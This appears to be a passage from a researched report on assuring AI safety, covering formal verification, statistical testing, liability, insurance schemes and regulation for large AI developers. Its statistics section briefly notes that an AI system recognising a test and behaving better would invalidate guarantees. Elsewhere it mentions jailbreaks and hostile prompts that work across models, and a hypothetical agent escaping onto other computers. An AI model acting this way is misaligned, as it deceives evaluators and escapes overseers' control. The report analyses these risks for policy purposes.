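| GPT-2 small | 124 million | Tiny changes to a prompt's numbers don't change the next token | Holds for 20 of 50 prompts and relies partly on sampling |
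| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | Tiny changes don't alter which token a part of the second layer gives most weight | Holds in 41% of cases and relies partly on sampling |
| Five open models | 4–70 billion | The chance that a reply passes a fixed check lies between two bounds | Covers one prompt at a time |
| Frontier-scale models in training | Not given | Dividing the training among many processors doesn't change the mathematics | Says nothing about behaviour |

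The two GPT-2 results come from Zhang and colleagues. For the smaller model, they certified 45 of the 50 prompts when they considered only the 20 most likely next tokens, but only 20 prompts when they considered the full vocabulary. Beyond the first layer, their method estimates error from samples, and on GPT-2 they double that estimate for safety. The result is not a strict proof, although attacks on 450 cases found no counterexample. Each case took about 45 minutes for the larger model.

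*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) handles much larger models because it doesn't analyse the weights. Its verifier runs the model on a prompt, reads the probability of every possible next token, and explores the most likely replies first. A separate check then passes or fails each finished reply. Suppose a reply fails if it contains a private email address. If the replies that have passed so far have a total probability of 60%, and those that have failed have 5%, the chance that the model's reply passes is between 60% and 95%. Exploring more replies narrows the range, and the bounds are valid whenever the verifier stops.

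A customer who required a 99% chance of a pass could already reject this model for this prompt. Showing that the prompt is safe would take longer, because the verifier would have to find passing replies with a total probability of 99%. If the most likely token has a 90% chance at every step, the most likely 100-token reply has a probability of 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000, so the verifier may have to examine a very large number of long replies. With the same budget, the verifier proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling-based method did.

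The check can be a text search, a program that looks for insecure code, or another neural network that classifies replies as toxic or not. Wadhwa and colleagues accept that harmfulness has "no complete formal specification", so their guarantee covers only the check's result.

*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes TrainVerify, which proves that a plan for spreading training over many processors is equivalent to the original model specification. This check on the developer's software could prevent an expensive failed training run, but a correctly trained model can still give dangerous advice.

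### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, propose to seek guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world. Their approach has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
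- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

Each part can be weak or strong. A world model may be a neural network that nobody understands or a set of equations that experts have checked. A specification may record the impressions of human judges, cover a few properties that engineers can write down, or encode everything people want, which is an unrealistic extreme. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10 and think strong guarantees need at least level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the range of possibilities it has not checked.

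The main attraction of verifying an AI system's plans is that nobody has to understand the system itself. An untrusted system can propose a plan, and people carry it out only if the verifier approves it. The system's number of parameters then hardly matters, but the guarantee depends on the world model used to check the plan.

### What a guarantee for a power grid would need

Suppose an AI system controls the batteries that support a national power grid. When a power station fails, the grid's frequency starts to fall from its normal 50 cycles per second (50 Hz). In a simplified model, the rate of fall in Hz per second is

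50 × P / (2E)

P is the lost power and E is the energy stored in the grid's spinning machines. The specification requires that the frequency never drop below 49.5 Hz. If P is at most 1.8 gigawatts (GW) and E is 150 GW-seconds, the frequency falls by at most 0.3 Hz per second. A proof that the controller always replaces the lost power within one second would guarantee that the frequency stays at or above 49.7 Hz.

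The guarantee fails if the assumed loss is too small. Suppose a lightning strike disconnects a power station and many small solar plants, for a total loss of 3 GW, and the batteries can supply only 1.8 GW. After one second the frequency is at 49.5 Hz and still falling by 0.2 Hz per second. In another 3.5 seconds it reaches 48.8 Hz, where Britain's grid starts to disconnect customers automatically. Much the same happened there in August 2019, when two large plants and many small generators dropped out after a lightning strike. The loss was nearly twice the reserve, and about a million customers lost power.

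For the proof to mean anything, the world model has to include at least:

- the energy stored in spinning machines at each hour, which falls as wind and solar power replace older plants
- the failures that can happen together
- the real response times of the batteries and of the protective switches on other generators
- sensor faults, communication delays and false readings from an attacker
- sudden changes in demand

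Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing every behaviour within a range, such as any rise in demand of up to 1 GW a minute, and proving safety for all of them, so the model doesn't have to predict what people will do. A wider range makes the guarantee more trustworthy, but the grid then needs more reserve, which its customers pay for.

The controller is also difficult to verify. Ammann concedes in *Safeguarded AI* that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a grid stable may be intractable, and proposes using a certificate instead, such as a Lyapunov function. This function gives every state of the grid a number, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the controller always makes that number fall, the grid must settle. Such a function is hard to find but much easier to check, so an AI system can do the search. The design also includes a monitor and a simpler backup controller that takes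 over if the grid stops behaving as the model predicts.

Even a good world model will sometimes be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the chance of an error is at most ε per step, a plan proved safe in the model is safe for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. A system that revises its plan every five minutes takes about 105,000 steps a year. If ε is one in a million, the yearly guarantee is only 90%. Raising it to 99.9% requires an ε of about one in 100 million, and confirming that by observation would take nearly 3,000 years. Rare failures still have to be tested for, but in the world model instead of the controller.

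### Objections and replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols, not physical things. Engineers formally verified software on the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but their proof covered only bugs in the code. According to an analysis Dickson cites, programming failures make up about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, so a perfect proof would leave the other 80%.

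Living things are much harder to model. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is an AI system that verifies whether the risk of harm from a DNA sequence stays below a set bound. Dickson thinks this would require simulating a virus in a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation may be harder still, since nobody knows where a chatbot's reply will end up, and even a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

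Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, makes a similar criticism in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Someone still has to show that the world model is accurate, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort working out directly what could go wrong.

Exact knowledge of a program isn't always enough either. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one commenter accepts that a proof can show a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But it can't show that the program's ordinary requests will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database, because nobody can list all the ways the rest of the internet might break.

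Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, usually unwritten ones. This is a good argument for building world models, but it doesn't show that they will be accurate. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out a complicated and dangerous plan, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing, because the AI system only needs to understand the world well enough for one plan to work, while a guarantee has to cover every plan and rest on a model that people can check.

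Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the proposal, defends it more modestly in the same discussion, arguing that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify and that the goal is to protect infrastructure, such as software, cryptography and the chips that AI runs on. Another reader accuses Dickson of attacking an exaggerated version of the proposal, which also mentions DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. That is a far easier problem if the forbidden sequences are on a fixed list, but such a synthesiser would block only the listed viruses, not new ones. The proposal includes both the list and the general risk bound, so its critics and defenders are partly arguing about different things.

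Tegmark suggests replacing the network with ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, he describes a system that extracts the algorithm a small network has learned, rewrites it in Python, and proves the program correct. In his example, the network had learned to add numbers. Addition has an exact definition, so the example doesn't show how to handle a task that lacks one, such as giving medical advice.

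Dickson expected AI to help more with proofs than with models of the physical world. The advances of 2026 fit that prediction, since AI-written proofs succeeded mainly in mathematics and software, where the statements to be proved are already exact.

### The change of direction at ARIA

ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, has tried to put these ideas into practice. Dalrymple was the first director of its programme, which has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The original plan in 2024 was to show that AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Ammann writes that ARIA also hoped to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

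ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple writes that ARIA stopped choosing a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because general models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the same abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to an open-source toolkit for writing and checking proofs.

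ARIA then cancelled a second round of funding for physical systems and made cybersecurity the first application. It had thought that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but now considers that assumption false. Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production software and hardware. Their targets range from systems that contain AI agents to the code on Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

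ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to failed experiments, and has let its existing projects on physical systems continue, so the changes don't show that guarantees for power grids are impossible. But the programme's money, like private investment, has moved towards code.

### What developers and customers can prove now

Three kinds of proof are already practical, at least for well-chosen properties:

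| Subject of the proof | Losses it could prevent | Losses it would not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Software the model writes | Crashes and break-ins through flaws that the specification rules out | Losses from a wrong specification or from unexpected effects on other systems |
| Access controls and infrastructure | Payments above a limit, or changes to files the model has no permission to touch | Harm from permitted actions, including bad advice |
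| Answers in fields with exact rules | Decisions based on answers that break the written rules | Losses from wrong rules, wrong facts or questions that the rules don't cover |

For software, the hardest step is still writing the specification, but sometimes an older program can serve as one. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI system that translates code from C into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. The proof has to show that the new program does the same thing as the old one. This rules out translation errors, but any mistakes in the original program's logic remain.

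Small losses can still add up under access controls. An AI agent with a verified limit of $50,000 a day could make $1.5 million in fraudulent payments in 30 days if nobody noticed. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest verified logins and AI chips that work only in certain places or have a remote off switch. These could help prevent theft or unauthorised use, but wouldn't make the authorised user's model more truthful.

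Checks against exact rules work for only some of the losses that worry insurers. Comparing the Air Canada chatbot's answer with the airline's written refund policy might have caught the mistake, but there is no similar rulebook for checking whether the statements behind the $110 million defamation claim against Google were true.

Dickson points out that someone who reaches a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether it matches the model the proof covers. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* offers a statistical test of whether two models produce the same distribution of text, within a tolerance. The test might eventually help, but so far it applies to weighted automata, a simpler kind of model.

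### Statistical guarantees and their assumptions

When a proof is not feasible, a developer can estimate how often a model fails. If 10,000 test prompts produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. This assumes that the prompts are a fair sample of what users will send, that the check detects every failure, and that the model behaves the same way in use as in testing.

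The first assumption is especially fragile. If 1% of real prompts are of a kind missing from the sample, the model might fail on all of them, and the guaranteed limit rises from 0.03% to about 1.03%. Attackers look for such prompts. Dalrymple and colleagues note that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of testing. Ordinary people's behaviour may also change after testing. For example, drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, which would make earlier test results too optimistic. An AI system that recognised a test and behaved better during it would invalidate the guarantee.

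Wadhwa and colleagues remove one source of error by bounding the probability of a bad reply to each sampled prompt, instead of judging the model by a few replies. They surrounded requests with randomly chosen hostile instructions and found, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of these contexts were risky for every model and task they tested. They suggest that developers publish these rates with their models, so that customers with access to the weights can repeat the calculation for the prompts they expect. The result still depends on choosing the right prompts and the right check.

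A statistical guarantee can lead a developer to delay a release or help an insurer set a premium, but it doesn't itself prevent losses. Like other test results, it helps with frequent, moderate losses but not with rare disasters or new kinds of attack.

Developers sometimes combine safeguards to lower the failure rate. If two filters each miss one harmful reply in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent, both miss one in a million. But if the second filter misses a tenth of the harmful replies that get past the first, both miss one in 10,000. Filters built on the same language model are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

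## Whether these pressures reach the developers of general-purpose AI

A company that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model can filter the replies and limit what the chatbot may do, but usually only the developer can repair the model. One fault in the model can affect thousands of the developer's customers at once. Large developers are much richer than the drone maker and can cause much larger losses, so liability and insurance affect them differently.

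### How much cover the developers have

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for AI risks. According to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, one person familiar with the policy thought the true figure was much lower. Everyone agreed that the cover fell far short of the multibillion-dollar claims OpenAI might face. Semafor noted that OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors, 200 times the reported cover.

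Anthropic has already faced a claim larger than that. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and insurance did not cover the whole bill (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The claim concerned how Anthropic obtained books, so an audit of the company's practices might have prevented it, but a proof about its model or a test of the model's answers would not have.

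Anthropic filed a prospectus (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026) on 26 October, before a planned public share sale. In it, the company warns that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). Anthropic adds that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

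Sellers notes that the prospectus also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. Developers' standard contracts usually cap what customers can recover, so the exposure depends on who received these promises and for what kinds of loss.

Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. The table compares that sum with Anthropic's settlement and three larger losses. Trout gives the figures for the NotPetya cyberattack and the pandemic, and the $100 billion catastrophe is a scenario from Trout and colleagues.

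| Loss | Approximate cost | Compared with $131 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion | 1% |
| NotPetya, 2017, worldwide | $10 billion | 8% |
| Hypothetical AI catastrophe, direct damage only | $100 billion | 76% |
| Covid-19, United States only | $16 trillion | 122 times as much |

Anthropic could pay for the damage from another NotPetya, so the threat of liability should make it careful to avoid a loss of that size even without insurance. But for a pandemic that causes a $16 trillion loss, reducing the yearly chance by one in 100,000 is worth $160 million a year to society and only $1.3 million to a company that can lose at most $131 billion. The gap is probably wider, because Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and those suppliers would compete with the victims for its money.

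### Why a few shared models defeat pooling

An insurer needs far more capital if all its customers can fail together, and even a weak link between their losses does much of the damage. Suppose again that each customer has a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. The expected loss is $10,000 each, and the standard deviation of one customer's loss, σ, is about $100,000. For n customers, the standard deviation of the average loss is

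σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

where ρ is the correlation between any two customers' losses. If ρ is zero, this comes to $1,000 for 10,000 customers and $100 for a million, so the insurer can predict its claims very well. If ρ is only 0.1, it comes to about $31,600 for 10,000 customers and still about $31,600 for a million. The insurer can't get below that figure by selling more policies.

A reinsurer that covers hurricanes in Florida can offset that risk by covering earthquakes in Japan. With AI, one fault could cause losses in both places, because three developers supply most of the market and businesses in both may use the same model. If customers were split evenly among the three, a fault in one developer's model would affect at most a third of them. But different developers' models may share faults, since they are trained in similar ways, and researchers have found hostile prompts that work on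 several companies' models. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks insurers can't afford to pay for "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

Proofs about the code around a model can limit the losses from a fault in the model. If 10,000 companies run payment agents on the same model, and each has a verified limit of $50,000 a day, the agents can't pay out more than $500 million in a day even if they all fail together. An insurer worried about a shared fault therefore has a reason to require such proofs from deployers. It can't require the developer to prove that the model itself behaves safely, because nobody can yet do that for a large language model.

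### Why developers may take too little care

Trout finds several reasons why the leading developers may be too careless without insurance, starting with a race for a market that may be worth trillions of dollars. Anthropic warned in its own filing that delaying or restricting a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position, EconoTimes reports. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators embedded in the company even if other developers don't, but will slow development only if the whole industry does.

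However, competing developers can still be cautious. According to *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026), Anthropic later delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI. Anthropic also says that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' interests with those of the people its conduct affects. The law lets its directors decide how much weight to give each.

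Safety research is also likely to attract too little money because competitors can copy the results. If a project costs $40 million and would cut expected losses by $15 million at each of five developers, it is worth $75 million to the industry, but no developer gains enough to pay for it alone. The industry's shared reputation creates the same problem, since a developer that prevents an accident also protects its competitors. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island hurt the whole American nuclear industry, including companies that had run their reactors well.

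Trout adds that young companies tend to neglect rare disasters, and that the developer most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. Suppose five developers estimate the chance that a new kind of model causes serious harm at 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 4%, and the true chance is 2%. If each would release the model at any estimate below 1%, only the developer that most underestimates the risk releases it. Better evidence would help most with this problem, because a test result that all five accept would bring their estimates closer together.

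### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When a smaller accident shows that a developer risked a much larger, uninsurable one, the court would add punitive damages for that risk.

Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, so the expected harm is $100 million. A developer with $131 billion can't pay more than that, so it expects to pay $13.1 million and can ignore the other $86.9 million. Suppose also that the same weakness has a 1% chance of causing a near miss, in which an agent escapes onto other companies' computers and does $10 million of damage before anyone stops it. If a court would add $8.69 billion in punitive damages for a near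 miss, the developer's expected payments would rise by $86.9 million and match the expected harm.

That award would be 869 times the actual damage. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above nine times compensatory damages are constitutional. Weil's best answer is that the Court has sometimes also considered the harm that could have happened. But the jury would then have to estimate that harm. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at one in 10,000 and another at one in 100,000, the right award changes by a factor of ten depending on which expert the jury believes.

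The proposal also depends on near misses happening before a disaster and becoming known. An agent that escapes may well cause small accidents before a large one, but someone who uses a model to design a virus might give no warning. A developer that expects an $8.69 billion penalty also has a large incentive to hide a near miss, so the proposal needs strong rules on reporting incidents.

If the threat of punitive damages worked, developers would mostly respond by buying tests and monitoring, which can reveal the weaknesses behind near misses. They could also have reason to buy some formal proof. In this example, halving the chance of a near miss saves about $43 million in expected punitive damages, which would pay for a lot of verification of the software that confines an agent.

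### Compulsory insurance and a developers' mutual

Governments could instead require developers to insure against catastrophes. Trout prefers a narrow mandate, with high limits, for the disasters that ordinary policies exclude, and would bar "pure captives", subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Google and Microsoft already have captives. If Google's captive insures Google, Google's shareholders still bear the loss, and the captive cannot realistically refuse to insure its owner.

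An insurance mandate would change the incentives of a poorer developer more than those of a richer one. For example, a precaution that cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points is worth $100 million a year to society. A start-up with $500 million to lose would save only $50,000 a year in expected losses. If the law required it to buy $10 billion of cover, and the premium reflected the risk, it would save $1 million. Anthropic, with $131 billion at stake, would already save $13.1 million without insurance, so a $10 billion policy would add little to its financial incentive.

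For the richest developers, the argument has to rest on the insurer's judgement. An underwriter isn't trying to release a model before a rival does, and may take a rare disaster more seriously than a confident founder would. Trout argues that insurers price catastrophes quite well when they knowingly cover them. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report estimated one per 20,000 years. The insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude. This is encouraging, but one success in one industry is weak evidence, and the two estimates may not have counted the same kinds of incident.

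A more immediate problem is that insurers don't offer that much cover. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer AI policies with limits in the billions by 2030, but only if they share data and build common tools. A $10 billion requirement today would either stop developers from operating or force the government to grant waivers, as the Pentagon did with its requirement for secure computers. Trout suggests the government could more or less force insurers to sell the cover through a joint company.

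Trout would prefer developers to form a mutual, a non-profit insurer they own together. The mutual would capture the whole $75 million benefit of the $40 million research project, so it would have good reason to fund the project. It could also inspect its members and charge careless ones more. American insurers are already exempt from much of federal antitrust law, but the mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a competitor.

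A mutual with five members can't spread risk very far. After a $50 billion catastrophe, each would owe $10 billion, at a time when frightened customers and investors might be leaving all of them. Members would also have to show the mutual's inspectors secrets that their rivals want. If three established developers controlled the board, they could set requirements that suited their own methods and kept newcomers out.

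Insurers under a mandate would mostly require tests and audits of practice, because they know how to use that evidence. A mutual would be more likely to pay for formal proof. If a proof about the software that isolates AI agents cost $10 million and all five developers could use that software, each would pay $2 million. A commercial insurer that paid for the proof might lose the benefit when a developer moved to another insurer.

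### Catastrophe bonds and a state backstop

Catastrophe bonds bring in money from investors outside the insurance industry. If a developer wants $200 million of cover, investors put that sum into a safe account and receive interest, plus 8% a year ($16 million) from the developer. If a defined event occurs, the money goes to the developer or the victims. Otherwise, the investors get it back when the bond ends. The investors can't fail to pay, because the money is already in the account.

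The bond has to define precisely which event triggers payment. A hurricane bond can use measured wind speed, but there is no similar measurement for an AI catastrophe. If the bond pays when total losses exceed $10 billion, lawyers may spend years arguing over which losses the model caused. Investors also like hurricane bonds because storms are largely unrelated to the stock market. A disaster at a leading AI developer could bring down share prices around the world, so investors would demand a higher return on an AI bond.

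Bondholders would pay experts to estimate the chance of the event, so these bonds would lead to more testing and modelling. They would be less likely to lead to audits of practice, because investors who hold small parts of many bonds rarely inspect the companies behind them. Formal proof would help sell the bond only if it clearly lowered the chance of the defined event.

Perhaps only a government can pay for the largest losses. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many stopped covering terrorism, which held up construction and aviation. The following year, Congress created a backstop under which insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses, and the government now reimburses 80% of insurers' losses above a deductible, up to a total of $100 billion a year. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the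 economy several trillion if insurers suddenly withdrew in the same way.

A free backstop would protect victims but make developers less careful, since taxpayers would bear part of the loss. If the government covered $90 billion of a $100 billion loss that had a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the fair price would be $90 million a year, and charging nothing would be a subsidy of that amount. The government could charge a price that depends on safety, or make audits a condition of protection. Without such terms, a backstop gives developers no reason to buy assurance.

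### How the Price-Anderson Act insures nuclear reactors

The United States has combined several of these remedies for nuclear power since 1957, when private companies hesitated to build reactors that they could not fully insure. Under the original Price-Anderson Act, they bought $60 million of private insurance and the government promised another $500 million. The present system relies mostly on the industry's own money:

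1. Each large reactor site carries $500 million of liability insurance, the most that private insurers will sell. It comes from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies.
2. If an accident costs more, the owner of every large reactor in the country has to contribute, up to about $166 million per reactor and no more than about $25 million in any year. With some 95 reactors, this brings the total to just over $16 billion.
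3. The Act caps liability at that total. Above it, Congress has promised to consider further compensation but has not committed itself to pay.

All claims go against the same fund, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. In a serious accident, the owner also gives up most of its legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence. A separate mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers damage to the owners' own plants.

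The second layer is a clever answer to limited capacity, because nobody has to set the money aside in advance. It also gives every owner a reason to care about the worst-run plant. Trout credits insurers with helping to reduce critical safety incidents more than tenfold, through inspections, safety ratings and risk models. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every reactor and can shut one down, and after Three Mile Island the industry set up its own body to inspect plants. These other safeguards make it hard to know how much of the improvement would have happened without insurers.

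Five AI developers could easily copy the $16 billion fund, since each would contribute $3.2 billion, or about 2.4% of what Anthropic has on hand. But $16 billion may be far too little. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima accident would cost about $190 billion, and an AI catastrophe might cost even more. A $1 trillion fund would require $200 billion from each developer, which is more than Anthropic has.

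General-purpose AI lacks other features of nuclear power. A reactor stays in one place and changes slowly, so an inspector can get to know it. Many American reactors belonged to regulated monopolies, which could pass the cost of safety on to their customers and had little reason to hide good ideas from one another. Every reactor also has a licensed owner who can pay into the fund. If a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of people can copy and modify the model, and the developer may not know who they are or be able to withdraw it.

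A Price-Anderson Act for AI would probably pay for inspections and audits of practice, as the original does. But its cap on liability would weaken the demand for evidence about losses above the cap. If the cap were $16 billion, a proof that prevented a further $100 billion of damage would save the developers nothing.

### Whether developers should choose their own verifiers

Some scholars and lawmakers would rather leave the checking to private verifiers than to insurers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the leading proposals. Under these, the state would decide what outcomes it wants, such as a low risk of helping terrorists, and license independent verification organisations that compete to certify developers. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, calls this a regulatory market. Its supporters expect private verifiers to understand the technology better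 than a government agency would and to update their standards faster.

Federal and state lawmakers in the United States have taken up the idea of using outside verifiers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot in which the state may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. California's SB 813, which would have given certified developers stronger legal protection, failed this session.

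An essay in AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that the insurer assessing the risk has its own capital at stake. The evidence from Gujarat supports this objection, since auditors there reported far more honestly once the factories no longer chose or paid them.

But developers choose and pay their insurers too. Cyber insurers that insisted on intrusive checks risked losing customers to insurers that didn't. CSIS notes that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. An insurer of AI developers would also need someone to test the models, and might hire the same verifiers.

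A licence can also give a verifier something to lose. Suppose that passing an unsafe developer raises the yearly chance of a $300 million claim by one percentage point. An insurer that makes this mistake has an expected loss of $3 million a year. A verifier whose licence is worth $50 million has an expected loss of $5 million if there is a 10% chance that the state will notice and revoke it, but only $500,000 if the chance is 1%. So a licensed verifier may be more careful than an insurer if the state regularly checks its work.

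The state could also choose the verifier and pay it from a fund that all developers contribute to. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research on how to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also propose standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a body that audits the auditors. Such reforms would answer much of the objection without anyone having to sell insurance against a catastrophe.

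Licensed verifiers would mainly sell audits of developers' practices, supported by tests. They would have little reason to demand a formal proof unless the state named a property that required one. For example, a state might require that no AI agent in training can change its own access permissions. That property concerns ordinary code, so a developer could realistically prove it.

### What the law already makes developers buy

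Laws in force or about to take effect mostly require disclosure and testing:

| Law | Main duties of the largest developers | What they have to buy |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Tests, which they may run themselves |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Tests, which they may run themselves |
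| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar disclosures, and a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Outside audits of practice |
| The EU's AI Act | Test models that pose systemic risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents | Tests, some by outsiders |

None of these laws requires a formal proof. The Illinois audit is the clearest new source of demand, though its value will depend on what the auditor is allowed to see. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a leading developer should cover its security and the models it uses only internally. They also want findings to expire automatically when an important assumption stops being true, because a new model or software change can make a report misleading within days. An auditor who visits once a year would miss many of these changes.

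A violation of SB 53 costs at most $1 million, too little to affect a large developer's plans. The European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. EconoTimes puts Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion, and at that rate the maximum fine would be about $1 billion. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their sale. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks developers to use independent evaluators but allows exceptions, for example when they can't find a qualified one.

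Anthropic has asked American lawmakers for stronger rules. Ghaffary (2026), in *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*, reports that the company's draft bill would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and let independent evaluators review the models routinely. The government could block a release that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI system beyond human control. The Trump administration has so far rejected calls for more oversight.

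The power to block a release could give developers a stronger reason to pay for assurance than any fine. If a tenth of Anthropic's revenue depended on a new model, each month of delay would cost it about $270 million, so it would willingly pay for tests that prevented a delay. Delays are also expensive for an aircraft maker, but it has to show that its product is safe before selling it. Under Anthropic's bill, the government would have to show that a model was dangerous, so a developer would gain less from proving its model safe than an aircraft maker would.

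OpenAI introduced safety cases in November 2026, and now requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. A safety case can combine all three kinds of evidence. To argue that a model in training can't reach the internet, OpenAI could use a proof about the network controls, attacks by testers on the running system, and an audit of who has permission to change the controls. OpenAI adopted safety cases voluntarily and can decide how much evidence is enough. An insurer or regulator that made its approval depend on the safety case could ask for the proof.
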